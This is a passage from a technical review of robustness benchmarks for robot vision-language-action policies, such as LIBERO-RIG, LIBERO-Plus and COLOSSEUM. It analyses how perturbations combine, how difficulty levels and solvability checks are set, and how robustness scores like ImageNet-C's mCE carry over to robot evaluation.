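| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 52.0 | 24.0 | 11.5 | 6.5 |

π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and UniVLA do about as well with no readings at all as when 10% of the readings are merely out of date, so they seem to rely on them very little. Yet noise in the pose cuts their success rates by more than half between the mildest and strongest levels. The simplest explanation is that the noise also reaches the arm's motion. Alternatively, these policies may treat zeros as a missing input but take noisy numbers at face value.

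Chen and colleagues' published settings list pose noise as entering at the "state" and missing readings at the "sensor". This suggests that pose noise reaches the arm itself, but it is not conclusive, because noise in the joint angles also enters at the "state" and does little harm. A direct test would be to run NORA, which receives no pose, with LIBERO-MOR's pose noise. If NORA's success rate fell, the noise would have to be reaching the arm.

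OpenVLA-OFT's near-total failure without readings also needs explaining, since random or frozen poses didn't hurt it in LIBERO-RIG. Cui and colleagues left the gripper's readings intact in their noise tests. If LIBERO-MOR sets those readings to zero too, the policy may be failing because it can no longer detect whether it is holding anything.

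## Applying several perturbations at once

A robot moved to a new kitchen faces a new tabletop, new lighting and a slightly different camera position all at once. Tests that change one factor at a time can predict its success there only if testers know how the losses combine. The simplest assumption is that the changes act independently, so the fractions of successes kept under each change can be multiplied. A policy that keeps 80% of its successes under new lighting and 50% after a camera move should then keep 40% under both.

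### Every perturbation active

COLOSSEUM also applies every perturbation that a task allows at once. The success rates of the four policies trained on the tasks then fall by more than 75% relative to their rates without perturbations. PerAct falls from 34.5% to about 7% and RVT from 43.6% to 6.4%. R3M and MVP, which rarely succeed without perturbations, have similar relative drops.

This is much worse than the 30 to 50% loss from single perturbations, but multiplying the effects of the single perturbations predicts most of it. For the seven axes that apply to all 20 tasks, RVT's retentions multiply to 15%, which matches its retention in the combined condition. PerAct's multiply to 28%, but it retains only 21% in the combined condition. That condition also includes other changes, such as object size, which could explain PerAct's shortfall.

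The averages don't show how much results differ between tasks. PerAct has some success on 14 tasks without perturbations, but its success rate falls to zero on nine of them when all perturbations are active. One of the nine is putting the basketball in the hoop, which it does every time in clean episodes and at least 48% of the time under any single perturbation. It still closes the laptop in 80% of episodes with all perturbations active.

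VoxPoser does slightly better with all the perturbations applied at once, rising from 32% to 40% on one of its two tasks and from 76% to 80% on the other. Pumacay and colleagues labelled the simulator's objects by name for VoxPoser, so it may not have needed to recognize them in the images.

They also trained PerAct on 100 demonstrations per task with every perturbation active. Its success in the combined condition rose to about 27%, roughly seven points below its ordinary score on unperturbed scenes. They infer that the perturbations make the tasks harder. That may be right, but the same number of demonstrations also had to cover far more variety, which could lower success even if no single scene were harder.

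Colosseum V2 has a similar condition, called All, which Morgan and colleagues count among the most challenging a policy may face. Its results are hard to interpret because the benchmark's language changes can't be combined. An instruction can't be both missing and made of random words. Which one All uses matters, since random words alone cut the success of the two-armed π0.5 by 91%, so the other changes can reduce it little further. Success without perturbations is also low, ranging on the two-armed tasks from 12.6% for π0.5 to 44.5% for ACT. A policy that starts so low can reach zero after one or two changes, and further changes then have no visible effect.

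### The pairwise test in LIBERO-Plus

To find out which changes interact, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six changes and each of the 15 possible pairs. They left out changes to the instruction because this policy largely ignores it.

Their measure, the compositionality gap, looks only at successful episodes. Imagine equal numbers of episodes with neither change, with only the first, with only the second and with both. Among the successes, the gap is the covariance between having the first change and having the second:

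gap = P(both | success) − P(first | success) · P(second | success),

where "first" and "second" each include the episodes with both changes. Write s00, s10, s01 and s11 for the success rates with neither change, only the first, only the second and both, and S for their sum. Then P(both | success) = s11/S, P(first | success) = (s10 + s11)/S and P(second | success) = (s01 + s11)/S. After multiplying out, most terms cancel:

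gap = (s00·s11 − s10·s01) / S².

The formula tests the multiplication rule, because the gap is negative exactly when joint retention is below the product of the single retentions, that is, when s11/s00 < (s10/s00) · (s01/s00).

Suppose the four success rates are 0.97, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The numerator is 0.97 × 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.60 = −0.092, S is 2.77, and the gap is about −0.012. Independence would have given a joint rate of 0.80 × 0.60 / 0.97, or about 0.49. A gap that looks negligible can therefore stand for a shortfall of nine points, and it's easier to compare the success rates directly. The expected rates below use the policy's clean rate of 97.1%:

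| Pair of changes | Each alone (%) | Both, if independent (%) | Both, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8 and 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Background and noise | 85.8 and 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Lighting and camera | 82.1 and 57.3 | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Layout and noise | 71.8 and 71.5 | 52.8 | 44.6 |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3 and 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| Lighting and starting pose | 82.1 and 39.1 | 33.1 | 29.7 |

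All 15 gaps are negative, and the joint rate falls short by 6.6 points on average. In a chi-square test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such a deviation, 12 of the 15 pairs fall below the usual 5% threshold. The test counts only successes, and including failures brings the other three pairs below 5%, so the shortfall is very probably real.

### Does a negative gap mean entangled features?

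Fei and colleagues conclude that the policy's learned representations are entangled. On this view, the network doesn't represent the background and the viewpoint separately, so a change in one disturbs how it processes the other. Entanglement would produce negative gaps, but so would several simpler mechanisms.

Two changes may use up the same margin for error. Suppose a grasp succeeds when the hand's position error is within a tolerance that varies uniformly between 0 and 5 cm across starting arrangements. A new background that pushes the hand 1 cm off course then eliminates 20% of the successes, and a camera shift that pushes it 1.5 cm eliminates 30%. If the errors point the same way, the two changes together push the hand 2.5 cm off course and eliminate 50%. The policy keeps 50% of its successes, compared with the 56% expected if the effects were independent, so the gap is negative even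 though the network may have processed the two changes separately.

In this example the drops add up, and adding fits the LIBERO-Plus results about as well as multiplying does. Adding the two single drops predicts the observed joint rates with an average error of 5.8 points, compared with 6.6 for multiplying. In eight of the 15 pairs, the two changes together lower the rate by less than the sum of their single drops.

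Statisticians often compare success rates on a third scale, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding the effects on that scale predicts a 19% success rate when background and camera change together, about half the observed 37.7%. Success rates for the other 14 pairs are also higher than predicted. Whether two changes "interact negatively" therefore depends on the scale, so the sign of the gap is weak evidence about what happens inside the network.

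A negative gap can also arise when the two changes cause failures from different starting arrangements, even if no arrangement fails only under the combination. If the robot fails from 20 of 100 arrangements under new lighting and from 40 others after a camera move, it succeeds from 40 under both changes, compared with the 48 expected if the failures were independent.

Finally, the changes can combine in the image before the policy processes it. A camera that moves back shows more of a new wall, and blur can erase the detail that separates a bowl from a patterned tabletop. This might explain why the two largest shortfalls both involve the background. Researchers could test for entanglement more directly by recording the network's activations under each change alone and under both, then checking whether the shift under both is roughly the sum of the separate shifts.

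### Following the same start through every condition

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, follow each initial state through all conditions because average success rates can't show whether two perturbations cause failures from the same initial states. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, has 400 combinations of task, initial state, and perturbation settings at each of three severity levels. A policy attempts each combination with six perturbations applied one at a time (scene camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, command execution, and wording), then with all six applied together at the same settings.

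They call it an emergent failure when a policy succeeds under every change alone but fails under all six. A compensated success is the reverse, in which the policy fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six. The net change is the joint success rate minus the share of starts that survive every single change:

| Policy and severity level | Emergent failures (%) | Compensated successes (%) | Net change (points) |
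|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA, level 1 | 16.5 | 12.5 | −4.0 |
| VLA-JEPA, level 1 | 9.8 | 8.8 | −1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, level 2 | 13.5 | 13.8 | +0.3 |
| π0.5, level 2 | 20.3 | 13.3 | −7.0 |
| VLA-JEPA, level 2 | 22.8 | 11.8 | −11.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT's net change is almost zero, but more than a quarter of its starts change outcome. VLA-JEPA, a policy that also learns to predict future states, fails in only 13% of joint episodes at level 1. Three quarters of those failures come from starts it solved under each change alone, so single-axis tests would not have revealed them.

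Either a shared margin for error or entangled features would produce emergent failures. Compensated successes are harder to explain, because it's not obvious why five more changes would turn a failure into a success. Two errors may sometimes cancel, but chance could produce many of these cases. A policy that succeeds in 95% of runs regardless of conditions would pass all six single-perturbation runs from only 74% of starts, so about 25% of starts would count as compensated successes by chance alone.

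Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests with new random seeds for the three policies that choose actions partly at random, and both rates moved by less than three points. They take this as a sign that randomness doesn't explain the pattern. But a rate produced by chance would be stable too, just as a coin keeps landing heads about half the time. It would be more informative to run a policy twice from the same start under the same condition and count how often the outcome changes.

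In the paired results, for five of the six policies and at every severity level, the share of starts that succeed under all six single changes is higher than the product of the six success rates. The excess is 4.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT at level 1. Starts that fail under one change therefore tend to fail under others, which counts against the explanation that the LIBERO-Plus gaps arise because different changes cause failures from different starts. Some of this overlap is trivial, however, because the product counts a start that fails even without any change six times.

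*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 VLAs on three combinations of changes drawn from visual, spatial and control categories. The average on its robustness score falls from 16.5 when the changes come from one category to 2.9 when they come from all three. Because there are only three combinations, the fall may partly reflect the particular changes in each rather than the number of categories.

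Their fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to how losses combine. Training π0.5 on demonstrations recorded under one combination raised its score on new scenarios with that combination by 31.8 points. Training on LIBERO-Plus data, which vary one factor at a time, raised it by only 10.9 points. If joint failures were just the sum of separate weaknesses, one might expect the single-factor data to fix more of them. But the combined data also matched the test conditions more closely, which alone could explain the difference.

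### Adding changes level by level

LIBERO-X accumulates changes in a fixed order, so each level keeps the changes of the levels below it. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned five VLAs on 2,520 new demonstrations, which people recorded in virtual reality for 600 tasks in 100 scenes. The averages below cover all five:

| Level | What it adds | Average success (%) | π0.5 (%) | Share of previous level's average kept (%) |
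|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in object positions | 39.4 | 65.2 | – |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 29.6 | 53.2 | 75 |
| 3 | Rearranged scenes, such as targets swapped with other objects, and irrelevant objects | 17.0 | 36.0 | 57 |
| 4 | New colours, textures and sizes, unfamiliar targets and look-alikes | 11.5 | 24.1 | 68 |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2 | 18.0 | 72 |

The step to level 3 causes the largest loss, both in points (12.7) and as a share of the remaining successes. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a failure to reason about relative positions. The 3.3-point loss from rewording, which they call modest, is small in points mainly because few successes are left by then. Rewording removes 28% of those successes, slightly more than the 25% that the larger position shifts remove at level 2, where the loss is 9.8 points.

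Level 4 combines changes of very different difficulty. π0.5 succeeds in 28.9% of episodes with look-alike objects but only 7.2% with unfamiliar ones. The other four policies succeed in about 2% or less of episodes with unfamiliar objects. An unfamiliar target also changes the goal given in the instruction, so level 4 partly tests new tasks.

The low scores at level 1 can't be due to the small position shifts alone. The policies had about four demonstrations per task, compared with 50 in the original LIBERO. They also had to finish within 1.1 times the average human completion time, and success kept rising as the limit increased to about 1.3 times that average.

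OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 29.0% of level 1 episodes after fine-tuning on LIBERO-X data, but in only 0.9% after fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus data, even though the LIBERO-Plus set has about eight times as many demonstrations. Wang and colleagues credit the more varied movements in the LIBERO-X data. However, the LIBERO-X data also cover scenes and tasks similar to those in level 1, which the LIBERO-Plus data do not, so the comparison can't isolate the value of varied movements.

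LIBERO-X adds its perturbations in a fixed order, so it can't show whether rearranging the objects would hurt performance as much without the position shifts, or whether rewording would matter more in an otherwise familiar scene. Testing each addition by itself on level 1 scenes would separate its own effect from its effect in combination.

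## Setting perturbation strength and checking that tasks remain solvable

When a policy fails every episode under a perturbation, testers can't tell from the score whether the policy is fragile or the perturbation made the task impossible. A perturbation that is too weak is just as uninformative, because every policy passes. Testers therefore need a range of strengths between these extremes and a solvability check, meaning evidence that the perturbed task can still be done.

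### Strengths fixed in advance

One way to build such a scale is to choose physical or image settings before testing any policy. Chen and colleagues give each perturbation in LIBERO-MOR three levels. For brightness, these change the light's intensity by 0.1, 0.4 or 0.75. Cui and colleagues use five levels in LIBERO-RIG and store the exact perturbation for each of 107,000 episodes in files fixed beforehand, so every policy faces the same episodes. Within a level, the size of a change normally stays the same and only its direction varies. The scales start small, to cover changes below the point where policies begin to fail, but Cui and colleagues don't claim that the low levels match the drift of real robots.

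Higher levels are usually harder. Cui and colleagues checked 304 combinations of policy, suite and axis, leaving out the control rate because its levels (25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 commands per second) aren't in order. Success changes with the level in 292 combinations, and in 287 of those it tends to fall as the level rises. But success can still rise sharply between levels of the same scale. On LIBERO-Object, Cosmos Policy succeeds in 71% of episodes after the scene camera moves 20°, 83% after 35° and 91% after 50°. It's unclear why the larger moves are easier.

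### Strengths defined by results

Fei and colleagues grade the difficulty of LIBERO-Plus variants by whether policies solve them. They generated 500 variants for each combination of four task suites and seven perturbation axes, 14,000 in all, and ran several policies on them. They then removed variants that all or most policies solved and rebalanced the rest, which left 10,030. They assigned each remaining variant a level based on how many of four policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) solved it. Level 1 means all four did, level 2 means three did, and so on to level 5, which means none did.

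These levels measure difficulty for four particular policies, so a different set of policies would produce different levels. Even a slight camera shift is level 5 if all four fail. Fei and colleagues nevertheless caption their plot of success by level as showing increasing intensity. The plot is informative only for the other six policies, because the four used for grading solve everything at level 1 and nothing at level 5 by definition. Confusingly, the paper also uses the labels L1 to L5 for fixed strengths of blur and fog.

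Removing the variants that most policies solve should push scores down. Each axis started with 2,000 variants, and the table compares success rates in the initial analysis with those in the released benchmark:

| Axis | Variants kept | OpenVLA-OFT, before and after (%) | NORA, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1,599 | 59.7 / 56.4 | 4.0 / 2.2 |
| Starting pose | 1,550 | 37.2 / 31.9 | 41.1 / 37.0 |
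| Layout | 1,525 | 77.1 / 74.2 | 63.9 / 62.1 |
| Noise | 1,601 | 76.7 / 75.8 | 17.6 / 12.8 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 85.8 / 88.7 | 31.0 / 45.7 |
| Background | 1,076 | 92.4 / 93.3 | 50.5 / 58.6 |

The scores fall on four axes, as expected, but rise on lighting and backgrounds, where Fei and colleagues removed the most variants. If the earlier scores cover all 2,000 candidates, NORA had solved only about 11% of the 858 lighting variants that were removed, so these can't all have been easy. The rebalancing probably had a larger effect there than the removal of easy variants. Either way, a LIBERO-Plus score measures success on a selected mix of variants, not the success rate under a randomly drawn change.

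Level 5 may also contain impossible tasks, since Fei and colleagues describe no solvability check for the test variants. They did check their training data, by replaying LIBERO's recorded actions in the changed scenes and keeping only the successful runs. They left moved targets out of that data because automatically generated motions were unreliable.

At most about 7% of the camera variants can be impossible, because a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training solves 92.8% of them. It is less clear how many of the episodes with new starting poses are solvable. The best of the ten policies in the initial analysis succeeds in only 50% of them, although other policies may solve some of the episodes it fails.

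### What each level costs

LIBERO-RIG's fixed levels allow a simpler summary. The table averages over its eleven axes and the eight policies that ran on all four suites:

| Level | Success (%) | Share of clean success kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.2 | – |
| 1 | 91.4 | 98.1 |
| 2 | 84.5 | 90.7 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| 4 | 59.1 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 50.9 | 54.6 |

Cui and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check that any loss of success was small. They required the whole confidence interval for the share of success kept to lie above 95%. Level 1 met this criterion and so looks harmless, but level 2 did not. An ordinary significance test couldn't have established that level 1 is harmless, because it may find no difference simply because there are too few episodes.

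The 95% threshold is a convention, and the result holds only on average. At level 1, moving the scene camera by 5° lowers NORA's success on LIBERO-Object from 92% to 35%.

Success falls steeply between levels 3 and 4 partly because of how the control rates are ordered. Level 4 contains the most harmful rate, 5 commands per second, where success averages 15%. Without the control-rate axis, level 4 would average about 64% instead of 59%.

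### Why level 3 means something different on every axis

The same level can be mild on one axis and severe on another:

| Axis | Setting at level 3 | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 20°, distance changed by a factor of 1.2 | 44.8 |
| Scene camera turned | 10° | 59.6 |
| Robot base moved | 5 cm, 10° | 69.2 |
| Rotated action frame | 10° | 75.2 |
| Field of view | 8° | 77.7 |
| Control rate | 50 commands per second | 78.6 |
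| Table height | 4 cm | 84.6 |
| Gripper pads | 15% | 84.6 |
| Wrist camera mount | 4°, 10 mm | 89.0 |
| Gain error | 20% | 90.8 |
| Noise in reported pose | 10 mm, 2° | 93.1 |

Cui and colleagues chose each scale separately, so a 20° camera move and a 4° twist of the wrist camera's bracket need not be equal in strength. The order of the rows therefore depends on these choices as well as on the policies. The most harmful axis also changes with the level, from camera position at level 3 to control rate at level 4 and the rotated frame at level 5.

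Comparisons between policies on one axis avoid this problem because they can use physical units. For example, π0.5 still succeeds in at least 80% of episodes when the scene camera is turned by 15°, OpenVLA-OFT by 5° and X-VLA by only 2°. A fair comparison between axes would need data on how often each change happens to real robots. Testers could then compare equally common changes, such as a camera shift and a bracket twist that each happen to one robot in ten within a year.

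LIBERO-Plus's levels are comparable across axes in a narrow sense, since exactly two of the same four policies fail on every level 3 variant. But this means axes can't differ in how many of these policies fail at a given level, so a harder axis can show up only as a larger share of variants at the high levels.

### Scripted experts and stated limits

COLOSSEUM bases its solvability check on the scripted experts in RLBench, the task collection it builds on. Each RLBench task comes with one of these experts, a motion planner that moves the arm through human-defined waypoints. From about 100 tasks, Pumacay and colleagues chose 20 whose waypoints remain feasible after the perturbations. When an object changes size, its waypoints move with it, and the size limits are set to suit each task. For example, when the task is to fit a square piece onto a peg, the piece can grow to 1.5 times its size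 but never shrinks, presumably because a smaller hole wouldn't fit over the peg.

If the expert succeeds, the arm can physically do the task. But the camera images may still lack the information a policy needs, because the expert gets its waypoints from the simulator. For example, COLOSSEUM's darkest lighting doesn't affect the expert but could leave a policy with almost nothing to see.

For LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues state two limits on every change. If x is the original component of the task, such as the object arrangement, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the perturbed one, then

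dist(x, x⁽ᵏ⁾) ≤ δₖ and d_TV(T, T⁽ᵏ⁾) > ε.

The first limit keeps the change small enough for the task to remain sensible, and the second keeps it large enough to matter. However, the paper gives no values for δₖ or ε and reports no runs that test whether the new tasks can be done. The second limit is also hard to apply because it uses the total variation distance, which compares probability distributions, and the paper doesn't specify which distributions represent the two tasks.

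A policy's success is stronger evidence that a perturbed task is solvable. π0.5 succeeds on some Goal suite tasks with moved objects, so OpenVLA's and π0's failures on those tasks are due to the policies' own limitations.

### Replaying a demonstration with the fault reversed

Cui and colleagues test some of LIBERO-RIG's faults by cancelling them. If the robot rotates every command by an angle dv, they replay a human demonstration with the opposite rotation applied first:

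a_comp = R(ẑ, −dv) a_demo.

The robot's rotation then restores the original command. For gain errors, they divide the demonstrated command by 1 + dv.

Even without a fault, replay succeeds only 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the suite, so that rate is the baseline. Replay succeeds 93% to 107% as often as it does without a fault when the rotation is cancelled, and 94% to 100% as often when the gain error is cancelled. Values above 100% are due to chance, since each rate comes from 20 replays and one replay changes it by five percentage points. The tests include the harshest level of both faults, so a controller that knows the fault can still do these tasks. It is harder for a policy, which must infer the fault from the arm's motion.

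A task can be solvable and still be a questionable test of the policy. Cui and colleagues had planned an axis for late commands. In a pilot, a 400-millisecond delay cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%, although replay with compensation solved every delay condition. They dropped the axis because a program around the policy can remove the fault by waiting for the arm to settle before requesting new commands. In their view, such an axis measures that program rather than the policy.

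That argument could exclude other faults too, since RoboAda's correction program also recovers much of the success lost to physical faults without changing the policy. The case for dropping delays is stronger because waiting removes the fault entirely, but this works only because LIBERO's objects stay still while the robot waits.

### A check that rejected solvable tasks

Replay works less well as a check of solvability when a perturbation changes timing or geometry. Cui and colleagues first adjusted the timing of recorded commands to match each new control rate, but the replays failed even under mild changes. They failed because a replay, unlike a policy, can't correct its own small errors, so the failures didn't show that the tasks were unsolvable.

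They replaced it with a tracking controller, which follows a demonstrated path but measures the arm's true position at every step and corrects course. A condition passed if the controller succeeded at least 80% as often as it did without the perturbation. They tested opposite directions separately for changes to the robot's base and the table height. The controller passed 14 of 20 control-rate conditions, 26 of 40 base tests and 10 of 20 table-height tests.

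Cui and colleagues then checked how policies had performed on the 30 rejected cases. In 29 of them, at least one policy reached 30% or more of its clean success rate, and in 17, at least one policy succeeded in more than 85% of episodes. In the remaining case, the largest base shift in the Goal suite, four policies still had 20 successes between them.

A weakness in the controller caused most of the rejections. In the Goal suite, which accounts for 25 of them, the controller succeeded about 58% to 68% of the time at every level, while the eight policies succeeded in 86% to 98% of episodes at the mildest table-height change.

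Using this check as a filter would have biased the results. Policies score lower on the rejected cases, so removing them raises average scores, most of all for the less robust policies. It also reverses the order of π0 and π0.5 on the table-height axis and drops one of the most revealing conditions, the Spatial suite at 5 commands per second, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 2% of episodes and π0.5 in 32%. Cui and colleagues now count all 210 conditions and publish the checks separately.

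A policy's success in an episode shows only that the episode was solvable. If the best policy succeeds in 30% of a condition's episodes, some of the other 70% could still be impossible. The replays have the same limitation, since they cover only two demonstrations per task.

### Whether the policy can see what it needs

Moving a camera doesn't change the physics, so the arm can always do the task, but a goal object may leave the picture. To check for this, Cui and colleagues replayed one demonstration per task under every camera direction and had the simulator label which object each pixel belonged to. They counted an object as visible in a frame if it covered at least 15 pixels, and flagged an episode if at least one goal object was visible in fewer than 5% of the sampled frames.

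This check flagged 2,017 of 40,000 camera episodes (5%), most often because the basket in the Object suite was missing. The flagged episodes are concentrated at levels 3 to 5 for camera position and level 5 for orientation. If nearly all of them fall there, they make up about a quarter of the 8,000 episodes at those levels, compared with 5% overall.

Policies often fail at the harsh levels even when the goal objects are in view. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Goal suite falls to 23% at the fourth camera-position level, where no episode is flagged. A flagged episode may still be solvable, since the wrist camera might show the basket once the hand gets near it. NORA has no wrist camera, so it would have to release the object without seeing where it lands.

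Instructions can lose essential information in the same way. LIBERO-MOR makes instructions ambiguous by dropping words for attributes and spatial relations, each with a probability of 92% at the strongest level. In the Spatial suite, where two identical bowls are on the table, "pick up the black bowl" doesn't identify the target. The success check still requires the original bowl, so even a policy that reads the instruction correctly has to guess which bowl to pick up.

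### Runs in which nothing should change

Another check is to run the perturbation software in a case where the success rate should stay the same. If the rate falls anyway, something other than the perturbation is responsible.

LIBERO-RIG contains such cases by accident, because some policies never receive the input that an axis changes. One example is NORA's small discrepancies on the wrist-camera axis. Another is LingBot-VA's success rate on LIBERO-Long, which rises from 95.0% to 97.2% under the strongest pose noise even though the policy never receives the hand's reported pose.

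Cui and colleagues also guard against the opposite problem, in which the software silently fails to apply a change and every policy looks robust. They confirmed that the pose noise enters the data fields that the policies use, and their program stops with an error if it would ignore a new table height.

Comparing clean scores with published ones catches other mistakes. An early version of the evaluation software wrongly converted X-VLA's target poses into relative motions, and its clean success rate fell to between 1% and 57%, depending on the suite. X-VLA's developers report about 98%, so the fault was obvious. If it had affected only the perturbed runs, X-VLA would have looked extremely fragile.

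### LIBERO-MOR's unexplained loss

A difference in set-up may also explain why policies lose so much success in LIBERO-MOR even under its mildest image changes. Chen and colleagues report that five of seven policies retain about 60% to 73% of their clean success when irrelevant clauses are added to the instruction, whether one clause or three. Their appendix shows a similar loss under the mildest settings of quite different perturbations:

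| Policy | Clean (%) | Pixel noise (%) | Brightness (%) | Shadow (%) | Joint-reading noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 71.5 |

Every policy loses between 21 and 33 points, even though the mildest shadow setting dims the light by only a tenth and turns it by 3°. Stronger changes often add little to the loss. For example, π0.5 succeeds in 74% of episodes at the mildest brightness level and 74.5% at the strongest. If brightness were causing the loss, a change more than seven times as large should lower success further.

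The limit of 220 steps is a plausible cause of the losses in the table, since it is less than half the usual limit for LIBERO-Long. That suite supplies 50 of the 200 episodes in each condition, so failing all 50 would lower the score by about 25 points, which is close to the losses observed.

However, this can explain the gap only if the clean runs had more time than the perturbed ones, and the clean scores suggest that they did. π0.5 fails only six of 200 clean episodes, so it completes at least 44 of the 50 LIBERO-Long episodes, which seems unlikely in 220 steps.

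The runs with five extra objects don't fit, because success rates of 93% for π0.5 and 88% for TBD-VLA are possible only if these policies complete many LIBERO-Long tasks. Those runs may have used a different time limit. Chen and colleagues note that some perturbed results for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT carry the identifier of an older version of the test plan, but don't mention TBD-VLA there. They confirmed in an audit that every episode ran and used the original success check, but these checks wouldn't reveal a difference in time limits.

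The flat part of the loss therefore probably comes from the test set-up, though the step limit is only a possible cause. Chen and colleagues keep the results for each suite in separate data files, which could be used to check this, since a shorter limit should hurt LIBERO-Long far more than the other suites. A more general test would be to run the perturbation software with every strength set to zero. If π0.5 then succeeded in 74% of episodes instead of 97%, the whole 23-point loss at the mildest brightness level would come from the set-up.

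## Summarizing robustness in one score

LIBERO-RIG measures a policy's success at five levels on each of up to eleven perturbation axes, which gives too many figures to compare at a glance. Condensing them into one score means deciding how to treat the policy's success without perturbations and how much each perturbation should count. These choices can change which policy looks most robust.

### Error ratios in ImageNet-C

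Researchers in image recognition faced this problem earlier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and pixel noise, to photographs at five strengths each. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of images that classifier f gets wrong under corruption c at strength s. The corruption error compares f with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

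CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

The division compensates for differences in difficulty. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into specks, but only 56.5% under changed brightness. In a plain average of error rates, a 10% reduction in AlexNet's errors would count 1.6 times as much under impulse noise as under changed brightness. After the division, both reductions count equally. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average next to mCE, so readers can see what the division changes.

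A classifier can have a low mCE just because it makes few mistakes on clean images. The relative form therefore subtracts the clean error first:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

The two versions can rank networks differently. ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more from clean to corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness had barely changed between the two networks.

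### What robot suites report

Robot suites count successes instead of errors, and most compare each policy with its own clean result instead of a reference policy. If C is the clean success rate and P the perturbed one, the main scores are:

| Score | Definition | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success | P | LIBERO-RIG |
| Drop | C − P | LIBERO-MOR |
| Retention | P / C | LIBERO-MOR |
| Percentage change | 100 × (P − C) / C | COLOSSEUM |
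| Harshest level passed | last level before success first falls below a threshold | LIBERO-RIG |

Percentage change is another way to express retention, so a retention of 60% is a change of −40%. It is undefined when a policy never succeeds on clean tasks. Pumacay and colleagues use percentage change to rank policies on COLOSSEUM's leaderboard. For axes that apply to only some of the tasks, they compute C from the same tasks as P.

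Later papers summarize COLOSSEUM results in different ways. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) gives a policy's average success rate, which is 64.0% for BridgeVLA. The survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the average decrease, and *TGM-VLA* (2026) gives the average rank across perturbations. A rank doesn't show the size of a lead. TGM-VLA beats BridgeVLA by 5.6 points when all perturbations are active, but it would have the same rank if it led by only 0.1 points. Adding another policy to the comparison can also change the average ranks.

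Even a single benchmark's figures can follow different definitions. When Morgan and colleagues reworded the instructions for the two-armed π0.5, they reported an average change of −24.0% in one place and −63.6% in another. The first figure is probably in percentage points and covers only tasks with at least 10% clean success. π0.5 averages 12.6% over all the two-armed tasks, so that average can't fall by 24 points. The second figure is relative to clean success and covers all tasks.

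The harshest level a policy passes has the advantage of physical units, but it depends on the threshold. Cui and colleagues use two thresholds, an 80% success rate and 90% of the policy's clean rate. With the 80% threshold, π0.5 tolerates a 10° rotation of the action frame and MolmoAct only 2°. With the relative threshold, both tolerate 5°. MolmoAct has a lower clean rate, so it needs only 76% success to pass, while π0.5 needs 87%. At 10°, π0.5 still succeeds in 84% of episodes and MolmoAct in 53%, even though the relative threshold gives them the same score.

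### ImageNet-C's formulas on robot data

Robot suites could use the ImageNet-C formulas by counting failed episodes as errors. For LIBERO-RIG, OpenVLA-OFT could replace AlexNet as the reference. When the scene camera turns, X-VLA fails in 67.1% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 29.9%, so X-VLA's error ratio is 0.671/0.299, or about 2.24. When the action frame is rotated, the ratio is 0.032/0.327, or about 0.10. The table gives the averages over all eleven axes, calculated from Cui and colleagues' published success rates. The last three columns are percentages of the reference, and lower is better.

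| Policy | Raw success (%) | Retention (%) | Error ratio | Relative error ratio | Relative, without pose noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 68 | 60 | 61 |
| Cosmos Policy | 80.8 | 83.0 | 85 | 91 | 90 |
| OFT-Plus | 79.6 | 82.1 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.1 | 78.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| π0 | 75.2 | 81.8 | 122 | 108 | 84 |
| X-VLA | 71.0 | 72.7 | 134 | 349 | 139 |
| MolmoAct | 59.5 | 70.4 | 208 | 122 | 134 |
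| NORA | 55.0 | 65.6 | 234 | 148 | 163 |

The ordinary error ratio ranks the models in the same order as raw success, but the gaps between them change. π0 is less than one point behind OpenVLA-OFT in raw success, yet its error ratio is 22% higher. The largest contribution comes from noise in the reported hand pose, where π0 fails in 8.8% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 3.6%. The noise affects neither of them much, and π0 fails more often even without it. MolmoAct's largest ratio, 4.3, also comes from pose noise, although it never receives the hand's pose.

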